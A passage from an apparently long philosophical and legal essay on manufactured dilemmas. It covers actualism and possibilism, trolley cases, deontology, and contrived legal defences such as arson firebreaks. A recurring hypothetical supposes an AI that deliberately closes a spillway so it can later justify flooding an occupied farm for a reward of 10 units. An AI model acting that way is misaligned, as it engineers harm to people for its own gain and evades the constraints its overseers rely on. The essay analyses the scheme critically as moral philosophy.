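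The flood example differs from Smith's case because the AI can no longer undo its earlier choice. When Smith says that he is going to kill Jones and so ought to do it gently, anyone can reply that he should leave Jones alone. On day 2, telling the AI to open the spillway is useless because the closure is fixed whatever it now decides, just as the broken promise is by Saturday. An obligation such as "if you have closed the spillway, save as many people as you still can" therefore has a much better claim to apply in full, though it still gives the AI no reason to have closed the spillway.

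### Planning around one's own future wrongdoing

Smith's case also raises the more general question of whether people should take their own foreseeable wrongdoing into account when they decide what to do. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Goldman devised in 1978 and which became central to Jackson and Pargetter's influential paper *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk.

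| What Procrastinate does | What happens to the student |
|---|---|
| Agrees, and writes the comments | Gets a first-rate job |
| Declines | Asks someone else, and gets a second-rate job |
| Agrees, and doesn't write the comments | Gets no job |

Procrastinate can agree to write the comments and then write them, but if she agreed, she would put the work off and never do it. Possibilists think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she can perform. Actualists think she ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing. The two sides disagree about whether she should treat her future failure as a fact to plan around, even if they share a view of what she is able to do.

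Possibilism can give alarming results. Suppose the student would commit suicide after getting no job. Possibilists still hold that Procrastinate ought to agree, although agreeing would lead to the student's death. Any sensible friend would advise her to decline. Possibilists reply that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the comments, and a conditional one to decline, given that she won't write them. They add that advice can be good to give even if it is false. If a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, telling him to turn right would be a mistake.

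The main objection to actualism is that it lets people escape duties through their own bad dispositions. Timmerman and Swenson (2019) illustrate this with two cases in *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People*. In one, Tammy has caught a stray cat. If she lets it go, she will choose to catch it again later and torture it for ten minutes, but if she tortures it for five minutes now, she will leave it alone afterwards. Actualism implies that she ought to torture it for five minutes, although she could choose not to torture it at all.

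In the other case, Gabi has $500. If she keeps it until tomorrow, she could use it to save three lives, but she knows she would buy herself a tablet computer instead. She therefore buys the tablet today to avoid doing wrong tomorrow. According to actualism, the purchase would be wrong tomorrow but is permissible today, since the three people die either way. Yet she seems at least as blameworthy for buying it today.

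Gabi has removed her own benign option, and an AI could reason in the same way. Suppose it knows that it would flood the farm on day 2 even with a working spillway, because it wants the 10 units. One person will then die whether or not it closes the spillway, so under actualism it has no reason to keep the spillway open. Once the spillway is closed, flooding the farm is the better of the two remaining acts. The AI has drowned someone in two steps, neither of them wrong by the simple actualist standard. Closing the spillway would have been wrong if the AI had been disposed to open it on day 2, so this standard permits more to an AI with worse dispositions.

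The AI could even be obligated to close off the spillway. Suppose it would fail to open a working spillway and let five people drown, but would divert the water if the spillway were closed off. Four fewer people would then die if the AI closed it off, so an actualist who looked only at the AI's immediate choices would have to require it to do so, as in Tammy's case.

### Replies and intermediate views

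Jackson and Pargetter reply that an obligation depends on which set of options is in question. Procrastinate ought to decline if the options are agreeing and declining, but she ought to agree and write the comments if the options are whole sequences of acts. She can still avoid breaking any obligation, because if she did agree and write the comments, it would not be true that she would fail to write them, and so she would have had no obligation to decline.

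This lets an actualist say that Tammy violates an obligation, since the best sequence open to her contains no torture. But Jackson and Pargetter then have to deny that if someone ought to do both A and B, they ought to do A. Timmerman and Swenson also complain that the view doesn't make clear which obligation to act on when two conflict.

Timmerman and Swenson also suggest tracing blame back to earlier choices. In their example, Daisy wants to skip a relative's party, so she takes a drug to forget that she promised to go. She misses the party with a clear conscience, but many people would still blame her for missing it, because she chose to forget. Likewise, if Gabi became selfish through years of selfish choices, an actualist can blame her for buying the tablet today even though buying it was permissible. If she had no way to become a better person, Timmerman and Swenson accept that she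 is not to blame. Tracing explains why a person who manufactures a dilemma can be blameworthy for a later act that was right at the time, but it is less helpful for an agent that never chose its dispositions.

They also argue that possibilism has a similar problem. Larry believes he will give $500 tomorrow to save three lives only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer. He hates reading philosophy, so he plays video games. He could play games tonight and still donate tomorrow, and since that is the most pleasant way to save three lives, possibilism doesn't require him to read. Yet he seems blameworthy for not taking the one step he thinks would get him to donate.

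Several views lie between the two. Securitists such as Douglas Portmore treat future misconduct as fixed only if the agent can't do anything now to prevent it. On this view, Procrastinate ought to agree if firmly resolving today to write the comments would lead her to write them, and to decline if no resolution she could make today would work. An AI on day 1 may well have more control over its future behaviour than Procrastinate does. It might schedule the spillway to open automatically, or hand the controls to its operators. If it could do either, then under securitism it could not defend its choice by saying that it would have flooded the farm anyway. Critics object that the view still excuses agents whose dispositions are too bad for any present intention to overcome.

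Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen prefer hybridism, the view that there are two kinds of "ought". One concerns what morality requires, regardless of the agent's failings. The other is practical and, as Timmerman explains, takes those failings into account. In this practical sense, someone sometimes ought to do a morally wrong act now to stop herself from doing a worse one later.

Michael McKinsey instead ranks obligations by level. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on actualism, Ben can press nothing and kill nobody, or press one of three buttons that kill one, two and three people respectively. He presses the third. He has failed in his primary obligation to press nothing, his secondary obligation to press the first button, and his third-level obligation to press the second. If he had pressed nothing, he would have had no lower-level obligations. Similarly,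 the AI's primary obligation on day 1 is to keep the spillway in service and open it when the storm comes. If it isn't going to do that, and would otherwise let the town flood, it has a secondary obligation to divert the water.

Hybridism and McKinsey's view seem to handle Tammy's case best, because they can explain why five minutes of torture is better than ten without implying that five minutes is all right.

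### Experiments on self-caused inability

The principle that "ought" implies "can" seems to let people off too easily when they have made themselves unable to do what they should. Holly Goldman (1976), in *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, imagines having promised to give her students a list of paper topics on Wednesday. She puts it off and arrives without one. She can no longer give them the list, so if "ought" implies "can", it is false on Wednesday that she ought to. One answer is to attach dates to obligations. On Monday, when she still had time to write the list, she ought to have been preparing to hand it over on Wednesday, and her fault lies in not having done so.

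Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether ordinary people accept the principle. Chituc, Henne, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, told participants about Adams, who has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version, Adams leaves on time but his car breaks down. In another, he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45. In both, he can no longer arrive by noon. The researchers asked whether it was still true at 11:45 that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. When the car had broken down, 68% said it was not, but 60% said it was when Adams had stayed at home.

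In their second experiment, 195 participants read about an adviser whose car breaks down on the way to meet his employer on a train. Participants' judgments about whether he ought to keep his promise correlated modestly with how much they blamed him, but not with whether they thought he could keep it. Twenty-nine participants said he could keep it, and had apparently misread the story. Without them, the correlation with blame was strong, and there was still none with perceived ability. A third experiment replicated the pattern for moral judgments, but not for judgments about what someone ought to do to satisfy his own desires.

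In the Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle* (2016), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the researchers, acknowledges that many people think it unfair to say that somebody ought to do the impossible, but he thinks morality is like that.

Other experiments suggest that the question misled people. Cohen reviews several in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*. In one, by Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri, a man called Walter promises to pick someone up from the airport and then has a serious car accident. Although Walter was apparently blameless, 80% of participants chose the answer that he was obligated to make the trip but physically unable to. This fits badly with the idea that blame is why the obligation persists.

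Miklos Kurthy and colleagues suspected that participants were just summarising the story, in which Walter had an obligation and then lost the ability to meet it. They reworded the answers so that people had to choose between "obligated, even if" he was unable and "not obligated, because" he was unable. This time 88% said he was not obligated. In another study, they used the original wording and asked people who had answered "obligated but unable" whether Walter still had the obligation after the accident, and 74% said no.

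Michael Hannon asked a similar follow-up question of people who had read about Adams staying at home. At first, 70% agreed that Adams still ought to meet Brown at noon. When asked to choose the statement closest to what they meant, 58% of those who had agreed chose one saying that Adams ought to have met Brown and should have left earlier. So at most about 29% of the original sample could have meant that Adams was still obligated to do something impossible.

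Cohen adds that people who want to blame Adams may look for an obligation to base the blame on. He also considers the proposal that anyone who is to blame for losing the ability to do something is still obligated to do it. This implies that a retired governor who culpably missed the chance to sign a bill twenty years ago is still obligated to sign it today, which is hard to believe.

The follow-up questions give good reason to doubt that most people think a guilty person still ought to do the impossible. People refuse to excuse him, but they can do that by saying that he ought to have left earlier. Anyone deciding what to do also has good reason to consider only what is possible. *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (2024) discusses the argument that "ought" must imply "can" because nobody can rationally deliberate about whether to do something impossible. An AI deciding what to do on day 2 gains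 nothing from considering an act it can no longer perform.

None of these stories is quite a manufactured dilemma. Adams stays at home because he doesn't want lunch, not to make some other wrong act permissible. No one in the stories has to choose between harming one person and letting five die. The experiments are about the duty the agent has left unfulfilled, and don't show what people would think of the harmful act that replaces it.

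### Diverting the water after a deliberate closure

Suppose the AI closed the spillway in order to flood the farm, and now that the storm has come, it has only two options left. Suppose also that one death instead of five would ordinarily be enough to justify diverting the water. The main views compare as follows.

| View | Closing the spillway on day 1 | Diverting the water on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
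| Donagan | Wrong | May be wrong, as may doing nothing |
| Hill | Wrong | Right, or at least permissible |
| Marcus | Wrong, partly because it creates the conflict | May be wrong even if it is the better act |
| Contrary-to-duty obligation | Wrong | What the AI ought to do now that the closure is settled |
| Actualism | Depends on what the AI would have done with a working spillway | The better act, if nothing worse would follow |
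| Possibilism | Wrong | The better act, as part of the best series still open |
| Securitism | Wrong, if the AI could have made sure that it would open the spillway | The better act, if nothing worse would follow |

Aquinas is harder to place. His followers in Capreolus's time would have insisted that the AI still has an innocent act available, and the only candidate is to leave the gates alone. Medieval writers used this kind of solution for a man who is hiding a fugitive when an enemy asks where the fugitive is. The man can refuse to answer, so he need neither lie nor betray the fugitive, and any evil that follows is the enemy's doing. But if the AI leaves the gates alone, the townspeople drown partly because it closed the spillway, so it can't say that their deaths are somebody else's doing.

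Actualists and possibilists disagree sharply about day 1 but little about day 2, because both ask what is best from the present onward, and by day 2 the closure is part of the situation. They could still disagree about day 2 if diverting the water would lead the AI to do something worse afterwards, such as flooding a second farm for another 10 units.

Hill's approach seems the most plausible for deciding what to do during the storm. The people in the town did not close the spillway, and it would be strange if the AI's earlier wrongdoing made their lives count for less. But his approach also gives the AI the permission it was trying to get, unless having created the danger changes what it may do to the person on the farm.

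## Whether the one who caused the danger may do the lesser evil

Hill's advice to the guilty seems to permit the AI to flood the farm. But an agent that caused a danger may have less freedom, or possibly more, to deal with it than someone who came upon it by chance.

In the trolley case, the person who can turn the trolley away from the five and onto the one might be a passing bystander, the driver, who fell off next to the switch after his brakes failed through no fault of his own, or a villain who sent the trolley towards the five because he wanted them dead. The AI that closed its spillway on purpose is most like the villain.

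### Whether causing the danger gives extra permission

In Philippa Foot's original trolley case, the driver is still on board. She compared him with a surgeon who could save five dying patients by cutting up a healthy one for his organs. Foot thought the driver should kill one person because he will otherwise kill five. If the surgeon does nothing, he lets five people die but doesn't kill them, and she thought killing was worse than letting die.

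Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, objected that a bystander may turn the trolley too, even though he would only be letting the five die if he did nothing. She later changed her mind. Kamm (2013) explains in *Who Turned the Trolley?* that Thomson argued in 2008 that the driver must turn the trolley but the bystander must leave it alone. Thomson relied on the principle that nobody may kill five people if he can kill one instead.

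That principle makes no exception for people who created the choice. If it is right, a man who wants a particular workman dead could first drive a trolley towards five other people, and so gain a permission to kill the workman that bystanders lack.

Kamm argues that the principle is false. Suppose the driver can stop the trolley only by pressing a button that topples a fat man off a bridge into its path, or by setting off a bomb that will kill somebody nearby. Either way he would kill one person instead of five, but both acts seem wrong. So the fact that he will otherwise kill five can't be enough to permit him to kill one. Kamm thinks the driver may turn the trolley for the same reason that a bystander may, and that this reason depends on how turning it kills. She suggests more generally that someone who would otherwise unjustly kill a larger number of people does not thereby gain a special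 permission to kill innocent people.

If Kamm is right, causing the danger can't give someone a wider permission to do the lesser evil than a bystander has. But the villain may still have the same permission as a bystander.

### The claims of the five and the one

The best argument for letting the villain turn the trolley is that the five people in its path need him to and did nothing wrong. If a bystander would be allowed to turn it to save them, it seems unfair that they should die because the only person at the switch is the one who endangered them.

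Thomson's 1985 explanation of the bystander's permission supports this argument. She proposed that people may make something that already threatens five threaten one instead, provided that doing so doesn't violate any serious right of the one. They may not create a new threat. For example, if a ceiling is about to fall on five patients, nobody may hold it up with a machine that releases lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. But if the fumes are already drifting towards the five, people may redirect them towards the sixth. Thomson adds that people may turn a trolley regardless of who or what sent it towards the five. In her example, the person who turns it isn't the villain who started it, but her explanation doesn't depend on that.

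The same reasoning applies to redirecting water. Kamm mentions redirecting a flood from a large city towards a small country town as a case with the same structure. The AI that diverts the storm water onto the farm is also redirecting an existing threat.

The argument against allowing it begins with the workman on the side-track. Thomson thinks that even a bystander wrongs the workman, though permissibly, by killing him to save the others. The workman has a stronger complaint against the villain, who endangered the five and now wants someone else to die to save them.

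Thomson's case of the guilty surgeon makes this complaint more vivid. The surgeon has poisoned five patients to inherit their money, and now repents. Each patient needs an organ, and if they die, he will have murdered them. He could save them by cutting up a healthy young man who has come in for a check-up, but Thomson says he must not. If saving five lives doesn't justify killing the young man, then saving five lives and improving the surgeon's "own moral record" doesn't justify it either.

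Because the surgeon has already poisoned the five, his choice now is between killing one person and letting the five die, in which case he will have killed them. So he can't reply that he is choosing between killing five and killing one. The villain at the switch and the AI on day 2 are in the same position.

But nobody else may cut up the young man either. Thomson's example shows that guilt doesn't give the surgeon a permission that other people lack, but it leaves open whether guilt can remove one that they have. Anyone may turn the trolley to save the five, so the villain can defend turning it without appealing to his moral record.

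The villain could lose his permission if he had earlier done something to the one person in particular. In another of Thomson's cases, a mayor has put picnic tables on a disused track and guaranteed that no trolley will ever come down it. A convalescent is eating lunch there when a trolley threatens five workmen on the main line, and the mayor is standing by the switch. Thomson thinks the mayor plainly may not turn the trolley, because his guarantee gave the convalescent a right against him. She was surprised that some people disagreed. Similarly, if the AI had assured the person on the farm that it would never send water there, it might be wrong for the AI to divert the flood, even if a passing engineer would be permitted to.

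### Whether a bad plan changes the answer

The repentant villain at least wants to save the five, but an agent that manufactures a dilemma wanted to do the harmful act from the start. An example is a villain who sends the trolley towards five strangers so that he has an excuse to kill his enemy on the side-track.

The doctrine of double effect would forbid this villain from turning the trolley. Under it, intending a harm such as someone's death is wrong, even as a means to a greater good, but a good enough outcome can justify a harm the agent merely foresees. The AI's case is less clear. The AI intends to flood the farm, but it would get its 10 units even if the person there escaped, so it may only foresee the drowning.

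Kamm gives a counterexample to the idea that intentions determine whether an act is permissible. A driver turns his trolley away from five people and toward one person only because he wants to kill that person, who is his enemy. She thinks turning it is permissible, although his motive affects the act's moral worth. Her driver didn't arrange the emergency, but if he had, the five would have just as much reason to want the trolley turned.

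The most plausible view is that the scheming villain may turn the trolley once it is rolling, and that he is still guilty of killing his enemy. Sending the trolley and turning it were two parts of one plan to kill a man, and he had no justification for starting it. The five have no reason to object to this verdict, since it doesn't require him to let them die. (Criminal law has to deal with a similar question about an arsonist who burns a firebreak to save a town from his own fire.)

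### The paradox of deontology within a single life

Most deontologists think it is wrong to kill one innocent person even to stop other people from killing five. Critics call this the paradox of deontology, because if killing is so terrible, it is odd to forbid the act that would lead to the fewest killings. A common reply is that the rule against killing is agent-relative, meaning that it requires each person not to kill but doesn't require anyone to minimise the total number of killings.

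Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, points out that this reply gives no guidance to someone who can avoid killing five people only by killing one. All the killings would be hers, so if she should be specially concerned with her own killings, she seems to have a good reason to kill one rather than five. The guilty surgeon could make the same argument for operating on the young man.

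Johnson rejects the view that people may break a moral constraint to minimise their own violations of it. She proposes that constraints are relative to times as well as agents. On such a view, a surgeon must not kill today, even if doing so would reduce the number of people he kills over his lifetime.

The exact wording of the rule matters. Hammerton (2017) compares four versions in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, using a case about promises. Sylvia has made equally important promises to César, Asha and Beth. Her promise to César is due now and the other two next week. Through no fault of her own, she can keep either her promise to César or the other two.

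| Rule | What it says about Sylvia |
|---|---|
| Don't break promises | She does wrong whatever she does |
| Don't break promises when you are able to keep them | Nothing, if "able" means able to keep all three |
| Break as few promises as possible overall | She should break César's |
| At each moment, break as few promises as possible at that moment | She should keep César's |

The rules work the same way for killing. The third rule would require someone to kill one person now if that were the only way to avoid killing two next week, and the fourth would forbid it.

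Hammerton notices a gap in the fourth rule. Someone who considers only the violations she would commit now has no reason to take even an easy, harmless step to avoid committing more later. This gap matters a great deal for manufactured dilemmas, because closing a spillway on a dry day kills nobody that day. Hammerton proposes adding the third rule and letting the fourth override it whenever they conflict. The AI would then have to keep the spillway open on day 1, since this violates nothing now and prevents a killing later.

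He also thinks all four rules are a problem for deontologists. The two that minimise violations look like a form of consequentialism in which each person has her own good to maximise, and the other two do not settle what to do in cases where most people think there is a right answer.

A different approach explains the rule by the victim's status. Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, develops Kamm's idea that people are inviolable, meaning there are things nobody may do to them even to prevent more acts of the same kind. On this view, the surgeon may not kill the young man because the young man is inviolable, so it makes no difference whether the five patients are the surgeon's own victims or somebody else's.

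The young man's inviolability seems to explain better than the surgeon's record why the surgeon may not kill him, because the young man would expect the reason to be about him. But inviolability doesn't explain by itself why it is permissible to turn a trolley onto someone who is also inviolable. Anyone who accepts both verdicts still needs an account, like Thomson's, of which ways of killing are permissible.

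### Adding and removing options

Removing an option can make a harmful act permissible, as destroying the Taser may do for the victim with a gun. Lazar and Graham, in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, describe a trolley case with the same feature. Six people are on the main track, one of them 50 metres ahead of the rest. The left-hand lever diverts the trolley before it reaches any of them, which saves all six but kills someone on a side-track. The right-hand lever kills the same person but diverts the trolley only after it has killed the person in front, so it saves five. Pulling the right-hand lever is clearly wrong when both levers work but permissible when it is the only one. Someone who wanted the person in front dead could therefore break the left-hand lever and then rescue the other five.

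An agent can also make an act permissible by adding an option. Under Kamm's principle of secondary permissibility, from her earlier work, an otherwise wrongful harm can become permissible when it replaces a worse harm that the agent could permissibly do, and would otherwise have done, to the same person. Suppose pushing a man into the path of a trolley would stop it and crush his leg. Pushing him seems wrong, even to save five people. But if the agent may turn the trolley onto him, killing him, and is about to do so, she may push him instead, since he would much rather have his leg crushed than die. Someone determined to push him could try to exploit this principle by laying a side-track that leads to where he is standing.

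Peter Unger's cases in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) are harder to explain. In one, a trolley is about to kill six people, and the agent can stop it only by using a remote control to send a heavy man on roller skates into its path, which will kill him. Most people think this is wrong. Unger then adds two options: the agent could switch the trolley onto a track where it would kill three people, or make it collide with a lighter trolley, killing that trolley's two passengers. When people consider all four options, including doing nothing, they tend to approve of using the skater, because only one person dies. Secondary permissibility doesn't explain the change, since the skater isn't one of the people whom the other options would kill.

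Unger concludes that people's intuitions about these cases are unreliable, because nothing about the skater has changed and nobody thinks the agent should take the added options. He trusts their approval and thinks their original condemnation was a mistake.

Kamm accepts that an option can affect what is permissible even if nobody would take it. But this is a good defence of a particular change in what is permissible only if someone can explain why the option matters. The spillway clearly matters because opening it would save everybody. It is much harder to explain why having the option to kill three people should make it permissible to kill the skater.

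Unger's criticism therefore does little to weaken the idea that closing a spillway can change what is permissible later. It is a bigger problem for the arguments about the driver and the surgeon, which rely on the intuitions that it is wrong to topple a man off a bridge or cut up a patient. If those intuitions are mistaken, any surgeon may operate, including the guilty one.

### Whether the creator may do nothing

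Lazar and Graham defend the common view that a lesser evil is often permissible but not required, so a bystander may let the trolley run. They think requiring an act is harder to justify than permitting it, particularly when the act harms someone who has done nothing to lose his protection. Requiring someone to kill the workman would endorse his death more strongly than permitting it, and would treat him as more available for other people's use. Saving five lives may therefore justify permitting that harm but not requiring it.

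Helen Frowe, by contrast, has argued that people are obliged to do the lesser evil in most cases, as Gordon-Solmon (2023) reports in *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options*. If Frowe is right, even bystanders are usually not free to refuse the lesser evil, so the villain usually has no such freedom to lose.

If Lazar and Graham are right, the villain arguably keeps this freedom, because their argument is about the workman's status, which is the same whoever is at the switch. But the five have a claim on the villain that they don't have on a bystander, because the villain completes their murder if he does nothing, while a bystander only fails to save them. That gives the villain a stronger reason to turn the trolley, and Lazar and Graham accept that a lesser evil can be required when the reasons for it are strong enough.

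Kamm's view also allows for a difference between the villain and an innocent driver. She denies that people who will otherwise kill have extra permissions, but she accepts that they may have extra obligations to use the permissions everybody has. She doubts that an innocent driver treats the five unjustly if he can't bring himself to kill someone, when the danger is largely due to factors beyond his control. That reason doesn't apply to the villain, because he sent the trolley on purpose.

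So whoever created the danger is probably no longer free to do nothing. An AI that closed its spillway on purpose couldn't justify letting the town drown by saying that nobody is required to kill. This is uncomfortable because the AI that wanted permission to flood the farm now has a duty to flood it. If the later act is to place any burden on the AI, that burden will have to come from what it owes the people it has put at risk.

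### What the creator owes

Someone who creates a danger should take the harm himself if he can. In Thomson's 2008 version of the trolley problem, as Kamm describes it, the person at the switch can also turn the trolley onto himself. Thomson thought that a bystander with this option must not turn it onto the one workman on the other track, but may let the five die rather than sacrifice himself. An innocent driver, in contrast, has a duty to turn it onto himself. Unger is stricter about bystanders. In his version, a bystander can turn a trolley away from six people towards either three people or one. Unger thinks that a bystander who is willing to kill the three should choose the one instead, even if he is the one.

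Kamm thinks Thomson asks too much of the bystander. People may sometimes impose sacrifices on others that they wouldn't volunteer to make. For example, a state may draft soldiers who had no duty to enlist, and a witness may give evidence that convicts another person even though he wouldn't have to testify against himself. But the villain, unlike the people in these examples, created the need for the sacrifice, so it is hard to see what he could say to the workman to justify saving himself. In the flood example, if the AI could send the water through the unoccupied building that houses its own computers, it should do that rather than flood an occupied farm.

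The duty extends to smaller costs. Kamm suggests that someone who will otherwise kill people may be permitted to spend his wealth on saving them even if this seriously deprives his family, while a bystander might not be. An AI's operators might likewise have to pay for an emergency pump that they could reasonably have refused to buy if they had played no part in the danger.

If somebody still dies, whoever created the danger owes compensation. Lazar and Graham think that a person who was merely permitted to do the lesser evil may owe the victim more than a person who was required to do it, because the first had a reasonable alternative. The villain was required to turn the trolley, but he had an excellent alternative earlier, which was not to send it, and his debt to the workman's family should depend on that earlier choice. For the same reason, he should pay all of it, although in an ordinary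 rescue it might be fair to ask the people who were saved to contribute. The AI, or whoever is responsible for it, should also give up the 10 units.

The person who created the danger may also become liable to harm, which means that others wouldn't wrong him by harming him to prevent a worse harm. Suppose a bystander can turn the trolley onto the workman or onto the villain who sent it. She should choose the villain, because he is liable to harm and the workman isn't. What she should do is less clear if she must choose between the workman and a driver who has done nothing wrong. Kamm notes that Thomson's later view might allow a bystander to turn the trolley onto the driver alone.

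The workman may defend himself too. Kamm thinks he may resist by sending the trolley back or towards the driver who turned it on him, even when that driver is acting permissibly. The five may die after all if he sends it back, but if he can send it towards the villain, no innocent person has to die.

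## How law treats people who create their own justification

A man wants to burn his enemy's farm without being guilty of a crime. He lights a forest fire that threatens a nearby town, then burns the farm to make a firebreak, a strip of burnt ground that the fire can't cross. The town survives. When a prosecutor charges him with arson for burning the farm, he argues that losing a farm was better than losing a town.

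Robinson uses this case to ask how criminal law should treat a contrived defence, a legal justification or excuse whose conditions the defendant deliberately created. The arsonist is much like the scheming villain at the trolley switch. Once the town is in danger, he probably ought to burn the farm, even though he wanted to all along. A court also has to decide whether to punish him, and for which act.

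### The choice-of-evils defence

Lawyers call the arsonist's plea necessity, or choice of evils. It is a justification, so a defendant who relies on it claims to have done the right thing, not merely to have an excuse such as duress. (Israel's Supreme Court has considered whether interrogators who use force on suspects can plead necessity.)

Under section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, a defendant has the defence if he believed his act was necessary to avoid a harm, and if that harm was in fact greater than the one his offence normally involves. Section 3.02(2) takes the defence away from some people who helped to create the emergency, depending on how their fault in creating it compares with the fault the offence requires.

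| How the defendant created the emergency | Offence requiring intention | Offence requiring recklessness | Offence requiring negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligently | Keeps the defence | Keeps the defence | Loses it |
| Recklessly | Keeps the defence | Loses it | Loses it |
| Deliberately | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Suppose the owner of the camper van with the defective muffler negligently started the forest fire and then burned a field to contain it. He could be guilty of negligent burning but not of intentional arson. The drafters didn't want courts to convict people of intentional crimes for mere carelessness.

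Nothing in the section covers a person who created the emergency on purpose. Read literally, it seems to leave the arsonist with a complete defence to burning the farm, while the careless camper may lose his. Robinson thinks this is an anomaly but that the wording supports it. The word "negligent" in section 3.02(2) might already include people like the arsonist, because a general rule elsewhere in the Code treats proof of purpose as enough for any offence that requires only recklessness or negligence. But then the drafters wouldn't have needed to add "reckless". They also dealt expressly with deliberate creation in the section on self-defence, under which someone who provokes an attack in order to kill or seriously injure the attacker can't justify using deadly force in the same encounter.

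DeGirolami prefers a reading that avoids the anomaly, under which a defendant loses the defence whenever his fault in creating the emergency matches the fault the offence requires. The arsonist would then be guilty of intentional arson. Stanley Yeo, whom DeGirolami cites, thinks someone who deliberately creates the emergency loses the defence to offences of recklessness and negligence but keeps it for intentional ones. Depending on the reading, the arsonist is guilty of burning the farm intentionally, of burning it recklessly or negligently, or only of starting the forest fire.

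American states have mostly avoided the anomaly. DeGirolami surveyed their laws and found none that expressly gives the defence to people who purposely and culpably created the emergency, although a good number had never addressed the question. The most common rule is New York's, which requires that the emergency arose through no fault of the defendant. Colorado's rule is stricter. Defendants there lose the defence if any of their conduct helped bring about the emergency, whether or not it was blameworthy. According to the Model Penal Code's commentary, such a rule would be hard on a man who breaks the speed limit to get his pregnant wife to hospital.

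### Tracing liability to the earlier act

German criminal lawyers have written much more about contrived defences than American lawyers have. They discuss them under the Latin name *actio libera in causa* (an act free in its cause), but authors use the labels differently. Finkelstein and Katz (2008), in *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats*, apply this term to people who arrange to commit a crime while they are not responsible for their actions, and extend it to contrived justifications. They use *actio illicita in causa* (an act unlawful in its cause) for people who know that they are likely to end up in such a state but don't intend to. Many German writers instead use that second term for self-made justifications. This report follows Finkelstein and Katz's usage.

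The traditional approach is to deny the defence and base liability on the earlier act. Suppose a man gets drunk in order to kill someone while he is too drunk to be responsible. When he started drinking he was sober, he wanted his victim dead, and what he did led to the death. Getting drunk therefore takes the place of pulling a trigger. The legal philosopher Michael Moore states the general idea very broadly, saying that a court can look anywhere in the past for one moment when the defendant acted voluntarily, had the required state of mind, and caused the harm. In the arsonist's case, that moment is when he lit the forest fire.

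But unlike a bullet, the arsonist decided to burn the farm and could have decided not to. Lawyers usually treat a free choice as breaking the chain of causes that leads back to an earlier act. Even a drunk has some control over what he does. If getting drunk were really the same as pulling the trigger, a man who drank in order to kill would already have committed attempted murder by drinking, even if he then changed his mind.

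Tracing also works badly for crimes defined by particular conduct, such as burglary, which requires a person to enter a building. Finkelstein and Katz imagine one thief who has himself hypnotised to commit a burglary and another who has himself shot from a cannon through a jeweller's window. Each is fully responsible when he makes his arrangements, but he has not entered a building at that point.

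Finkelstein and Katz's most important objection to tracing may be that it would also count innocent people as guilty. Suppose a man sees a painting he hates in a shop, buys it and destroys it. Destroying it before he bought it would have been a crime, so he has deliberately created the condition that makes the act lawful, yet nobody thinks he is guilty of anything. Anyone who traces the arsonist's guilt to his earlier act needs to explain why the same reasoning doesn't make the buyer guilty, and Finkelstein and Katz find no explanation in the traditional approach.

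The obvious difference between the two men is that the shop agreed to sell the painting, so buying and destroying it wronged nobody, whereas the farmer never agreed to lose his farm. But to use this difference, we have to consider the buyer's two acts together, not just look for a single guilty moment.

### The earlier self as an accomplice

Other lawyers treat the earlier self as an accomplice of the later one. This solves the burglary problem, because an accomplice doesn't have to carry out the crime himself. If one man hypnotises another and sends him into a house to steal a television, the first is guilty of burglary even if he never goes near the house. A thief who arranged his own hypnosis would be guilty as an accomplice to himself. The approach also allows for the later self to change his mind, since an accomplice's partner can always back out.

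Treating a person's earlier self as an accomplice of his later self is less convincing for justifications. Accomplices usually share the justification of the person they help, so someone who hands over a match for a lawful firebreak commits no crime. If the arsonist is justified in burning the farm, his earlier self has only helped with a justified act. Finkelstein and Katz suggest that an accomplice shouldn't share a justification if he maliciously created the other person's need for it. That seems right, but then the reason for convicting the arsonist is that he maliciously created the need, and imagining him as two people adds very little.

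They also doubt that cooperating with oneself is as blameworthy as cooperating with someone else. Suppose A pays B to kill C. Under prevailing law, A may be guilty of attempted murder once he pays, even if B has done nothing yet. If A instead spends the same money on a gun to kill C himself, he probably has not yet done enough to be guilty of attempted murder.

The difference can also work in the defendant's favour. In an example from the German legal theorist Joachim Hruschka, a witness takes a drug that makes him lie under oath while he isn't responsible for what he says. If A had secretly given B the drug, neither would be guilty of perjury, because B was not responsible and A was not under oath. Applying the analogy would therefore acquit a witness who drugged himself, a result its supporters do not want.

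### Hruschka's secondary duty

Hruschka's own solution is to add a secondary duty to the primary duty not to burn other people's property. Under the secondary duty, people must not put themselves in a position where they may have to burn it to prevent something worse. This legal duty resembles Marcus's duty to arrange one's life so that conflicts are rare. Breaking the secondary duty is not a crime in itself, but if harm follows, the person can't use the defence they created. For example, a man who takes a pill to make himself insane and violent, and then kills the person he hoped to kill, can't plead insanity.

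German writers call this the *Ausnahmemodell*, or exception model, because it makes an exception to the ordinary rules of responsibility. So Hruschka doesn't need to show that taking the pill was a killing, or that the later self was somebody else's partner. Finkelstein and Katz think this may be the most promising approach, though they acknowledge that Hruschka escapes several objections partly by saying the ordinary rules don't apply.

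The weakness is that Hruschka doesn't say how far the exception extends. The man who bought the painting also created the condition that made his later act lawful. Hruschka would surely not convict him, but Finkelstein and Katz find no principle in his account that explains why. Hruschka also developed his account mainly for excuses and leaves open whether it covers justifications such as contrived self-defence, so applying it to the arsonist extends it beyond the cases he built it for.

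### Keeping the defence and punishing the earlier act

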